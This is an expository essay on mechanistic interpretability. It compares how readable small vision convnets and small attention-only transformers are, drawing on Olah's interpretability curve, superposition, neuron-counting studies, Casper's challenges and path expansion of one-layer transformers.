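# Why small language transformers have been easier to interpret than small vision convnets

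## The observation and the terms needed to discuss it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically in many small steps to improve the network's score on some task. Nobody writes down the steps that the finished network follows. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, compared the weights to a compiled program for which no source code ever existed. He described the aim of the field as turning the weights into something like source code.

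Much of the early interpretability work studied convolutional neural networks, which classify images, and transformers, which predict text. Size seemed to have opposite effects on how easy the two were to interpret. Researchers found parts of small image classifiers that they could barely describe, and larger classifiers looked clearer to them. But transformers with one or two layers contained mechanisms that people could read off the weights, while large language models stayed mostly opaque.

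### The curve and the objection to it

The image half of this observation became widely known through a graph that Olah liked to draw, which Evan Hubinger (2019) included in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post for AI safety researchers. The graph plots a model's interpretability against its strength. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients show directly how much each input counts. It then drops into a "Valley of Confused Abstractions". Olah's theory was that models of middling strength lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Interpretability rises again in stronger models: Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Somewhere around human-level performance the curve turns down again, because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien to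 people. In a comment under the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" and added that the alien concepts would be very useful to anyone who could absorb them, though doing so would take more and more effort.

The shape matters because, if it is right, interpretability gets easier just as AI systems approach human ability. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, thought the evidence was weak. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but he argued that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how a network builds them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot recover many simple human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

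The language half of the observation entered the discussion in December 2022, when a short forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, reproduced an exchange with Neel Nanda. Nanda doubted that the valley exists, at least in language models, because a one-layer transformer is easier to understand than a big one, a pattern Nanda called "completely unlike images". Nanda had worked on such models first-hand. In the main study of them, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda, Olah and colleagues (2021) turned the weights of very small transformers into readable tables of word patterns. In the two-layer models they also found the induction head, a mechanism that continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word.

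The post's writer was not persuaded that this contradicted the curve. Perhaps a one-layer transformer belongs at the far left, next to linear regression, and today's large language models are still in the valley. That is possible, but it requires a reason why a tiny transformer would be on the hill when a tiny image model is already in the valley. Olah considers an image classifier with a single hidden layer "very hard to understand". Another commenter proposed that the vertical axis measure the total amount of a model's ability that people understand. People may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does only because it does so little, so this amount could still follow Olah's curve.

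Olah's own answer played the graph down. It came from a talk in about 2017, and even then Olah had meant it as a vague intuition. Olah still thought there was some trend in image models, harder first and then easier, while stressing that the observations behind it were qualitative and unsystematic. The reply then offered several hypotheses about the cause:

- Weak models cannot express the right concepts, so they use a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the right concepts would be. This was the idea behind the original curve.
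- Small models, or rather the small datasets that go with them, encourage overfitting, the fitting of individual training examples, and overfitting makes features less interpretable.
- Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons to hold them, may be less common in the later and larger models.
- Overfitting may cause superposition, since a feature that detects one training example is almost never active, and rarely active features are the easiest to pack together.
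- Other combinations are possible: a weak model's odd heuristics might themselves end up in superposition.
- The whole trend may be peculiar to vision, or to the particular models Olah happened to study.

Olah suspected a mix of quite a few of these. He was more definite about language models, where he said superposition is "really the driving force" because the features of language are typically much sparser than those of images.

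Nanda's response added a possible explanation to Olah's list. Nanda had also taken apart a tiny network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) and found it very clean. Nanda guessed that discrete inputs, such as numbers or words, suit clean logical algorithms better than continuous inputs do, and that an image model must use many of its parameters just to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Nanda joked that this might be overfitting. The whole exchange was similarly speculative, because although its participants had spent years looking inside networks, none had measured what they were debating.

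### What a convnet computes

An image reaches a convolutional neural network, or convnet, as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer contains a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5 for each colour, and the network lays it over every patch of the image in turn, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. A patch that resembles the filter's pattern gives a large sum. The network then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a new grid that records where in the image the pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of these grids. In symbols, the activation of neuron *j* at position *p* is

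a_j(p) = ReLU( b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ij(d) · a_i(p + d) )

where *i* runs over the neurons of the layer below, *d* over the offsets inside the filter, and b_j is a constant. The weights w do not depend on *p*, so a pattern learned in one corner of the image works in every other corner. After the last such layer the network converts its grids into one score for each class, and training pushes up the score of the correct label.

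Researchers usually count a filter as one neuron, however many positions it is applied to. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. According to the online journal Distill, that is few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time.

### What a transformer computes

A language transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at every token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. An unembedding table then converts the final sum at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the score of the token that actually came next.

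Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work side by side, and the heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. At position *i* a head computes

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, W_V and W_O are matrices of learned weights, and A_ij is the share of its attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, which can be the same position or an earlier one. The head computes these shares by comparing x_i with each x_j through two more matrices. So separate matrices determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them, a point that Elhage and colleagues relied on heavily.

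A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It feeds the residual stream into a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds weighted sums of the results back to the stream. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The transformers in the 2021 study had at most two layers and were attention-only, meaning they had no MLP blocks.

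### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at some angle or text being in French. Researchers have not settled which properties qualify. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that would include an arbitrary blend of cat and car. The second counts any property that people understand, but a network that predicts protein structure might find a real chemical regularity before any chemist does. They leaned towards the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably give it a neuron of its own, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Olah has also said in person that there is no compelling definition, and that he would like one that doesn't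 depend on humans.

Curve detectors are a well-studied example. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Besides looking at pictures, the researchers rotated an image and found that one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next in the family began to fire. They also set the weights of a substitute circuit by hand, following their theory of how curve detection works, and it closely mimicked the original.

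A circuit is a set of features or components, with the weights joining them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors belong to a circuit in which each takes its input mainly from cruder line and curve detectors one layer earlier, through 5-by-5 grids of weights. When the earlier detector responds to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve, and when it responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. Anyone who knows what the two neurons respond to can see from the grid why the weights have the values they do. In a transformer, the components may be attention heads.

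Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons that each respond to five features stands for 25 possible connections between features.

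One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elsewhere in InceptionV1 a neuron detects cars, from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer the network has no dedicated car neuron, and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The geometry permits a great deal of this. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Suppose feature *i* has the direction W_i, of length one, and is present with strength x_i. The layer's activation is then the sum Σ x_i W_i, and a later neuron that tries to read off feature *k* receives

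x_k + Σ_{i≠k} x_i (W_i · W_k)

The second term is interference from every other feature present. It does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

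Olah's remark about language seems to conflict with the original observation. If language has sparser features than images, language models should have more superposition and more polysemantic neurons than image models, and people should find them harder to interpret. In his talk, Olah does report much more superposition in transformers than in vision models. Whether that conflicts with the clarity of tiny transformers depends on what clarity means.

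### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" can apply to a unit, a computation, or an account of a network. A neuron is interpretable if a person can describe what makes it respond, as with the curve detectors. A computation is interpretable if someone can follow from the weights how the network gets from its input to its output. An account of a network is good to the extent that it predicts behaviour on new inputs or after a change to the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also ties understanding to prediction. Its method for reverse engineering is to split the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and then validate the descriptions.

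Filan complained that researchers could describe the neurons in image classifiers without being able to say how the network built them. A plausible explanation of a network's components can also fail to predict their behavior. Olah has recalled studying how language models do arithmetic by feeding them only arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw interesting patterns and developed a partial explanation. It failed on the full range of training text, where the components that had seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, often as their main function.

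Attention-only transformers show that we can understand a model's computation even if we can't describe its individual units. The residual stream has no natural axes. Rotating it, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single dimension to mean something. Elhage and colleagues therefore use "neuron" only where the architecture singles out particular axes, as a nonlinear function does in convnets and MLP layers. Their 2021 study multiplied matrices together until the calculation's inputs and outputs were both tokens, which need no interpreting. The models it explained had no MLP layers, and so no neurons that could be polysemantic. But attention heads can also have several unrelated jobs, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so leaving out the MLP layers does not entirely remove the difficulty.

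The claim about images was mostly about individual neurons. Olah was impressed by how many neurons a person could label in AlexNet and InceptionV1, and disappointed by how few there were in smaller models. The curve is about reading weights only at its left-hand end, where linear regression sits with its coefficients, so its meaning changes partway along. Nanda's claim about transformers was mostly about reading a computation from weights, in models without MLP layers. Neither Olah nor Nanda appealed to tests of prediction.

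This makes the contrast less direct than it sounded on the forum. It compares the neurons of small convnets with the attention heads of small transformers. The 2021 study left out transformer neurons partly because its authors had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they called a major weakness of the work. Language models may well be harder to interpret than vision models if we compare their neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote a year later that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models, whereas InceptionV1 has many. A fairer comparison would be between small convnets and small transformers that still have their MLP layers, or would examine how much of a small convnet's computation anyone can read from its weights.

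## What was found inside small image classifiers

The claim that small vision convnets are harder to interpret is based on a qualitative, unsystematic ranking that Olah gave in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. The ranking runs from a digit classifier that anyone can understand, through several models that Olah found hard to understand, up to InceptionV1. Other researchers have measured how interpretable neurons in image classifiers are, but only for networks in the upper part of this range. The best evidence for the lower part is a single case study of a small convnet, which was quite easy to interpret.

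### Olah's ranking step by step

The simplest network in the ranking has no hidden layer. It classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and it computes one score for each digit *c*:

score_c = b_c + Σ_p w_cp · x_p

Here x_p is the brightness of pixel *p*. Each digit has 784 weights, one per pixel, so its weights form a picture. The picture for 0 typically shows a ring of positive weights around a negative centre, so ink on the ring raises the score and ink in the middle lowers it. The ten pictures and ten constants make up the whole computation. Olah called this model easy to understand.

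The next network puts one hidden layer between the pixels and the scores. With ReLU neurons, the score becomes

score_c = b_c + Σ_h v_ch · ReLU( b_h + Σ_p w_hp · x_p )

Each hidden neuron still has 784 weights that can be drawn as a picture, but the picture no longer shows what counts towards a digit. The neuron raises some of the ten scores and lowers others, unless the ReLU sets its output to zero. To explain why the network classified an image as a 3, a person would have to add up the contributions of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and many of their pictures don't look like part of any digit. Olah found this kind of network very hard to understand.

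Olah found larger convnets trained on MNIST, or on the small colour photographs in CIFAR, perhaps slightly easier to interpret, because their filters sometimes form clean patterns. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was "noticeably more interpretable", with quite a few neurons that a person can describe. InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, was clearer still. Google entered it in the 2014 contest, and many papers call it GoogLeNet.

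| Classifier | Input | Classes | Training images | Hidden layers | Olah's impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | 28×28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 0 | easy |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 28×28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 1 | very hard |
| MNIST or CIFAR convnet | 28×28 grey or 32×32 colour | usually 10 | 50,000–60,000 | several | perhaps slightly easier |
| AlexNet | 224×224, colour | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 7 | noticeably clearer |
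| InceptionV1 | 224×224, colour | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 21 | clearer still |

The top two rows differ only in the hidden layer, so the obvious cause of the first drop in clarity is that the network stops being linear. The later rise is much harder to explain. Between the CIFAR convnets and AlexNet, the images become about fifty times larger in area, the number of classes grows a hundredfold, the training set becomes over twenty times bigger, and the network becomes deeper and wider. Any of these changes could have made the neurons clearer. AlexNet and InceptionV1 share their training images and classes, but InceptionV1 is larger only in depth and number of neurons. It has 6.8 million parameters to AlexNet's roughly 60 million, so measuring size by parameters would reverse their order.

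### Counting neurons that match a concept

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a count instead of relying on impressions. They combined several collections of photographs in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, into a dataset called Broden. One pixel can carry several labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, gives the example of a pixel on a black cat's left front leg, which counts as cat, leg and black.

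The method treats every neuron as if its job were to outline one of these concepts. It runs all the photographs through the network and finds the level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The regions above that level form the neuron's outline, M. For each concept, the method compares M with the region L that people labelled:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas summed over the dataset. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its neurons detect. A threshold of 0.04 is generous, since the two regions need to share only a twenty-fifth of their combined area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but left the order of the networks the same.

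They also asked people about an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a description that people had given in an earlier study, compared with 126 of 256 in the second layer. So "quite a few" in Olah's account of AlexNet may mean roughly half to three quarters, at least for the scene-trained version. For the 194 last-layer neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

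ResNet, a very deep network from 2015, detected the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking agrees with Olah's on the one pair of networks that appears in both. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth is responsible, but a layer with more neurons also has more chances to match a concept. The last layer of their ResNet has 2,048 neurons, while AlexNet's has 256. They tested the effect of width in part by building an AlexNet with 768 neurons in that layer. It detected many more concepts than the original, although its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Increasing the width to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons barely raised the number of different concepts. Width therefore explains some of the gap, and something else, perhaps depth, explains the rest.

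Other experiments kept AlexNet's architecture but changed its training. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, possibly because a scene contains many objects to detect. Ten other networks were trained on self-supervised tasks, where the answers come from the data rather than from human labels, such as reordering the pieces of a picture or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

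Small changes in technique mattered too. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, seemed to help, since AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. These networks had nearly identical layouts yet differed widely in how many neurons matched a concept, so size can't be the whole explanation of Olah's ranking. The dropout result fits Olah's suspicion that overfitting plays a part.

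Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a blend of the old ones. A matching rotation in the next layer undoes the blend and leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual neurons more closely than chance would, even though the network's accuracy didn't require it.

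Nobody could use Broden to extend these counts down to the MNIST networks, because handwritten digits contain no lamps, cats or kitchens.

### Asking people to predict what activates a neuron

A second way to measure clarity is to test whether people can predict a neuron's response. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this test on nine ImageNet classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convnet with 89 million. The set included ordinary and widened ResNets, two vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens), and two models first trained on 400 million captioned images.

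Participants saw two photographs, one that activates a given neuron very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. For reference, they had nine other images at each extreme. These were photographs in one condition and, in the other, synthetic images that a computer had adjusted to push the neuron's activation up or down. The researchers drew 84 neurons at random from each model, and 30 people judged each one. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

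With photographs to help them, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did somewhat worse. Neither more parameters nor the 400 million extra images improved interpretability. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret.

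Even the 80% came from tests that used the most extreme photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when people had synthetic images as help. People had learned to recognise what activates a neuron most strongly, but not much about how it behaves otherwise. Anyone who judges a neuron by its top images faces the same limit.

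Paying people to judge every neuron would be far too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with a model of how similar two images look to people. The automated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across neurons. They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. Model averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of around −0.5. The clearest neurons scored about 0.95 in almost every model, so the models differed mainly in how low their worst neurons scored. Within a network, wider layers tended to be more interpretable.

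The 2024 study also tracked one ResNet through training. Its neurons became much clearer during the first pass through the data, reaching a score of 0.93, and then slowly became less clear as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. The neurons were clearest after one pass, when the network was still weak, which is some evidence against the idea that weak models are hard to interpret because they rely on confused concepts. But a lack of training may have quite different effects from the lack of neurons that makes a tiny network weak.

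The rankings in both studies now look less secure. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that a participant can succeed by elimination, for example by seeing that one of the two photographs resembles the weakly activating examples. To measure this, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, by 83% to 80%, but measured from these baselines ViT-B/32 is ahead by 27 points to 23. Nobody has published the same correction for GoogLeNet, so its lead might shrink or grow. The automatic score probably has the same flaw, since it also compares the photographs with the weakly activating examples.

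Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. In one, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to appear, and in the other they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. This reduced the problem of neurons with several meanings. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a standard classifier trained on labels scored 86, and four models of about the same size trained on unlabelled or captioned images scored between 71 and 80. The scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet, but with six models, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. A smaller version of the label-trained classifier scored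 80, and people agreed slightly less in their descriptions of its features. This is weak evidence for Olah's view, because it compares only two models.

### Why these measurements leave the small networks open

The smallest model in the 2023 study, GoogLeNet, is the clearest in Olah's ranking, so the study begins about where the ranking ends. If the newer models really are less clear, that could still fit Olah's curve, which falls again beyond human-level performance. The newer models may have passed that point on ImageNet. The results of these studies therefore don't settle whether the valley exists.

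The 835 models in the follow-up include many compact ones, but all of them finished their training on ImageNet, so none classifies MNIST digits or small CIFAR photographs. The survey covers a wide range of architectures, but not the differences in classes, image size and training data that accompanied the rise in Olah's ranking.

Tiny networks may also behave differently because they have less room for features. GoogLeNet has thousands of neurons and can represent many features with a neuron each, even if it packs others together, while a hidden layer with a few dozen neurons can do this for far fewer. The finding that wider layers are clearer is consistent with this, but it compares layers inside large networks, where width varies along with depth and other properties. The photograph task would need some redesign to test the idea on an MNIST network. With only ten kinds of digit, a participant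 who saw nine 7s among the examples would often pick the right image by looking for another 7, whatever the neuron computes.

### Reverse-engineering a small convnet

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the rules behind their labels. Casper thought that interpretability researchers too often chose problems that suited their methods, and wanted a test that the solvers had not picked. One of the networks was a small convnet that sorted MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it and described how in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023).

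They had four hints: there were two labels, the network labeled 95.58% of test images correctly, the labeling rule was simple, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might be useful.

They began at the output. Only the difference between the two class scores matters, and the final weights show how much each of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer adds to that difference. They then plotted these neurons' activations for all the images, using principal component analysis to reduce the 200 dimensions to the two along which the activations vary most. The points formed a V, with images that the network put in class 0 near the corner and those in class 1 out along the arms. They also computed, for each neuron, an image that strongly activates it, and most of these images looked like either a 1 or the negative of a 1. The hint picture was at the very end of one arm. Nothing in the dataset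 explained the other arm, but the hint picture landed there when they reversed its black and white.

The network puts an image in class 1 if it is very like the hint picture or very unlike it, and in class 0 otherwise. The likeness measure, chosen by trial and error, multiplies each pixel of the image by the matching pixel of the hint picture minus one half, then adds up the products. The rule puts an image in class 0 if this sum falls in a middle band, and in class 1 otherwise. It reproduced 96.2% of the network's answers.

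Casper's actual rule used a different measure, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of the image and those of the hint picture. The two are almost the same. If every pixel x_p of the image and c_p of the hint picture is either 0 or 1, then |x_p − c_p| = x_p + c_p − 2x_p c_p, and therefore

Σ_p |x_p − c_p| = Σ_p c_p − 2 Σ_p x_p (c_p − ½)

The first term on the right is constant, so one measure determines the other exactly. On MNIST the match is only close, because the digits have some grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

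Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested their account by altering the network's neurons. They identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting detectors to zero gave confusing results at first, because zero was not the resting level of the neurons that detect the negative. When they set neurons to their lowest observed value instead, the predictions held. Without the 31 detectors of the negative, the network did no better than chance on images that resemble the negative and almost as well as before on images that resemble the 1. Removing the 48 detectors of the 1 had the opposite effect. In a stricter test called causal scrubbing, they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on a different image, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their account was right. The network kept 93% to 94% of its answers.

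This explanation is much fuller than any that had been given of a typical neuron in AlexNet. It covers the last hidden layer and the output of a small convnet trained on MNIST, predicts the network's behaviour, and holds up under interventions. The last hint certainly helped. In a retrospective, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper regrets having given it, because one person used the picture to guess the rule without looking inside the network. But he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have managed without it. Several other people who tried one or both challenges had got stuck.

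A bigger reservation is that the task is simple. The algebra shows that the rule compares the image with a single template and checks whether the result falls between two limits. That is only slightly more than the network without a hidden layer does for each digit. Telling ten digits apart in many people's handwriting takes more than one template, and a convnet that does so may well be as hard to interpret as Olah found such networks to be. However, *MNIST FeatureVis*, an undated web article, charts the main circuits for each of the ten digits in another MNIST classifier, which suggests that networks for ordinary digit recognition may also be interpretable.

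Casper's other challenge was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The rule defining the classes was a deliberately awkward mixture of inequalities and rounded powers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network reached its answers, mostly through its embeddings, with the attention layer doing very little. But they argued that nobody could recover the rule from the network, because it had never learned the rule and instead filled in answers from nearby examples. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification. In the one contest that compared a small convnet with a small transformer, people therefore recovered the convnet's rule but not the transformer's. The large difference in the rules' simplicity probably explains this result better than the difference in architecture.

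### Splitting neurons that have several meanings

If small convnets are hard to interpret mainly because their neurons are polysemantic, separating each neuron's meanings should make the networks clearer. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows a way to do this in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Neuron 1660 in that layer responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

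Their method estimates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to neuron 1660, once for clocks and once for cauliflowers, and then compares the two lists. If clocks and cauliflowers shared some visual property that the neuron detects, the lists should be similar. They were fairly different, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 (identical patterns would score 1), which is below the researchers' limit of 0.5 for polysemantic neurons. The method then replaces the neuron with three, without changing the network's output. The first loses the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that matter mainly for clocks. The third keeps only the inputs that belong to neither, which the network subtracts because the first two neurons both include them.

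Across all the neurons split in this layer, two of the new neurons responded to their own concepts at 114% and 125% of the original strength, and to each other's concepts at −9% and −21%. The third was almost inactive. At least in these cases, the two concepts had reached the original neuron through largely separate paths, and the weights contained enough information to separate them.

In the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder raised the interpretability score of a ResNet-50 layer from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. It brought no clear benefit on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, as expected if GoogLeNet's neurons are clear because fewer of them have to represent several features.

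However, ResNet-50 is a large network. Hesse and colleagues also define polysemantic neurons through pairs of classes, so their method suits late layers better than early ones. It would be easy to try on a small convnet trained on MNIST, whose ten digits make only 45 pairs, compared with 499,500 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

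## How one- and two-layer attention-only transformers can be read from their weights

Elhage and colleagues could turn tiny attention-only transformers into tables of tokens because these models mostly just multiply by matrices and add, except in the step that computes where each head attends. Their models had zero, one or two layers, usually with 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions in the residual stream and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can mostly be merged into the adjacent weights.

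### No layers: a table of token pairs

With no layers at all, the model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Let t be a list of 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the current token's place in the vocabulary. With W_E for the embedding table and W_U for the unembedding table, the model computes

scores = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token. The column for "Barack" holds the score of each token that might follow, and "Obama" should have a high one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since the model predicts from the current token alone, its predictions are best when each score matches the logarithm of how often the row's token follows the column's. The table therefore approximates the statistics of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens. The fit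 can't be perfect, because W_E and W_U together have about 77 million weights and the table has 2.5 billion entries.

### One layer: where to attend and what to predict

A one-layer model adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream before unembedding it. With W_OV standing for the product W_O W_V, and A^h_ij for the share of attention that head *h* gives to position *j* from position *i*, multiplying everything out gives

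scores_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from the input tokens to the scores. The first term is the direct path, the same bigram table as before, which now accounts for whatever the heads do not. Each head adds a term, written A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E). A^h moves information between positions, and the product in parentheses transforms the vector at each position. The method requires linear layers, so a convnet's ReLUs would prevent it.

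The product in brackets is another token-by-token table, called the OV table after the output and value matrices. Its column for "keep" lists how much each possible next token gains or loses when the head attends to "keep". A second table, the QK table, determines where the head attends. It combines the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, with which the head compares positions:

s_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

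A^h_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Here s_ij is the QK table entry for the current token and one earlier token. The softmax in the second line turns the scores for all available positions into shares that add up to one.

To read a head, a person picks an earlier token and looks up which current tokens attend to it most strongly and which next tokens it promotes when attended to. Together, these give a skip-trigram, a pattern "A ... B then C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the odds of the next token C. Elhage and colleagues found many skip-trigrams by searching for the largest matrix entries.

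| Earlier token | Current token | Next token promoted | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | the typesetting language LaTeX |
| nbsp | closing bracket and ampersand | nbsp | an HTML code for a space |
| Ralph | R | alph | a name that the tokeniser has split |
| Israel | K | nes | the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

The "Ralph" entry looks odd because of how the tokeniser splits words. A tokeniser usually merges a word with the space before it, so " Ralph" is a single token in the middle of a sentence. After an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the less common "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph". At "R", the head attends to the whole name earlier in the text and predicts "alph".

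Most of the heads copy in a similar way. They raise the odds of a token they attend to, but only when it could plausibly follow the current token. Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of the OV tables. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of the same mixture, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a group of tokens raises the odds of that same group. A random table should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the positive ones clearly dominated in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model. This is strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the odds of some tokens when the head attends to them.

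The split into two tables also causes a peculiar kind of error. Suppose one head promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". From "in" and from "at" it attends to "keep", and "keep" then promotes "mind" and "bay". But the OV table takes no account of the current token, so the head must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". In effect the model has to write a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens each:

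f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

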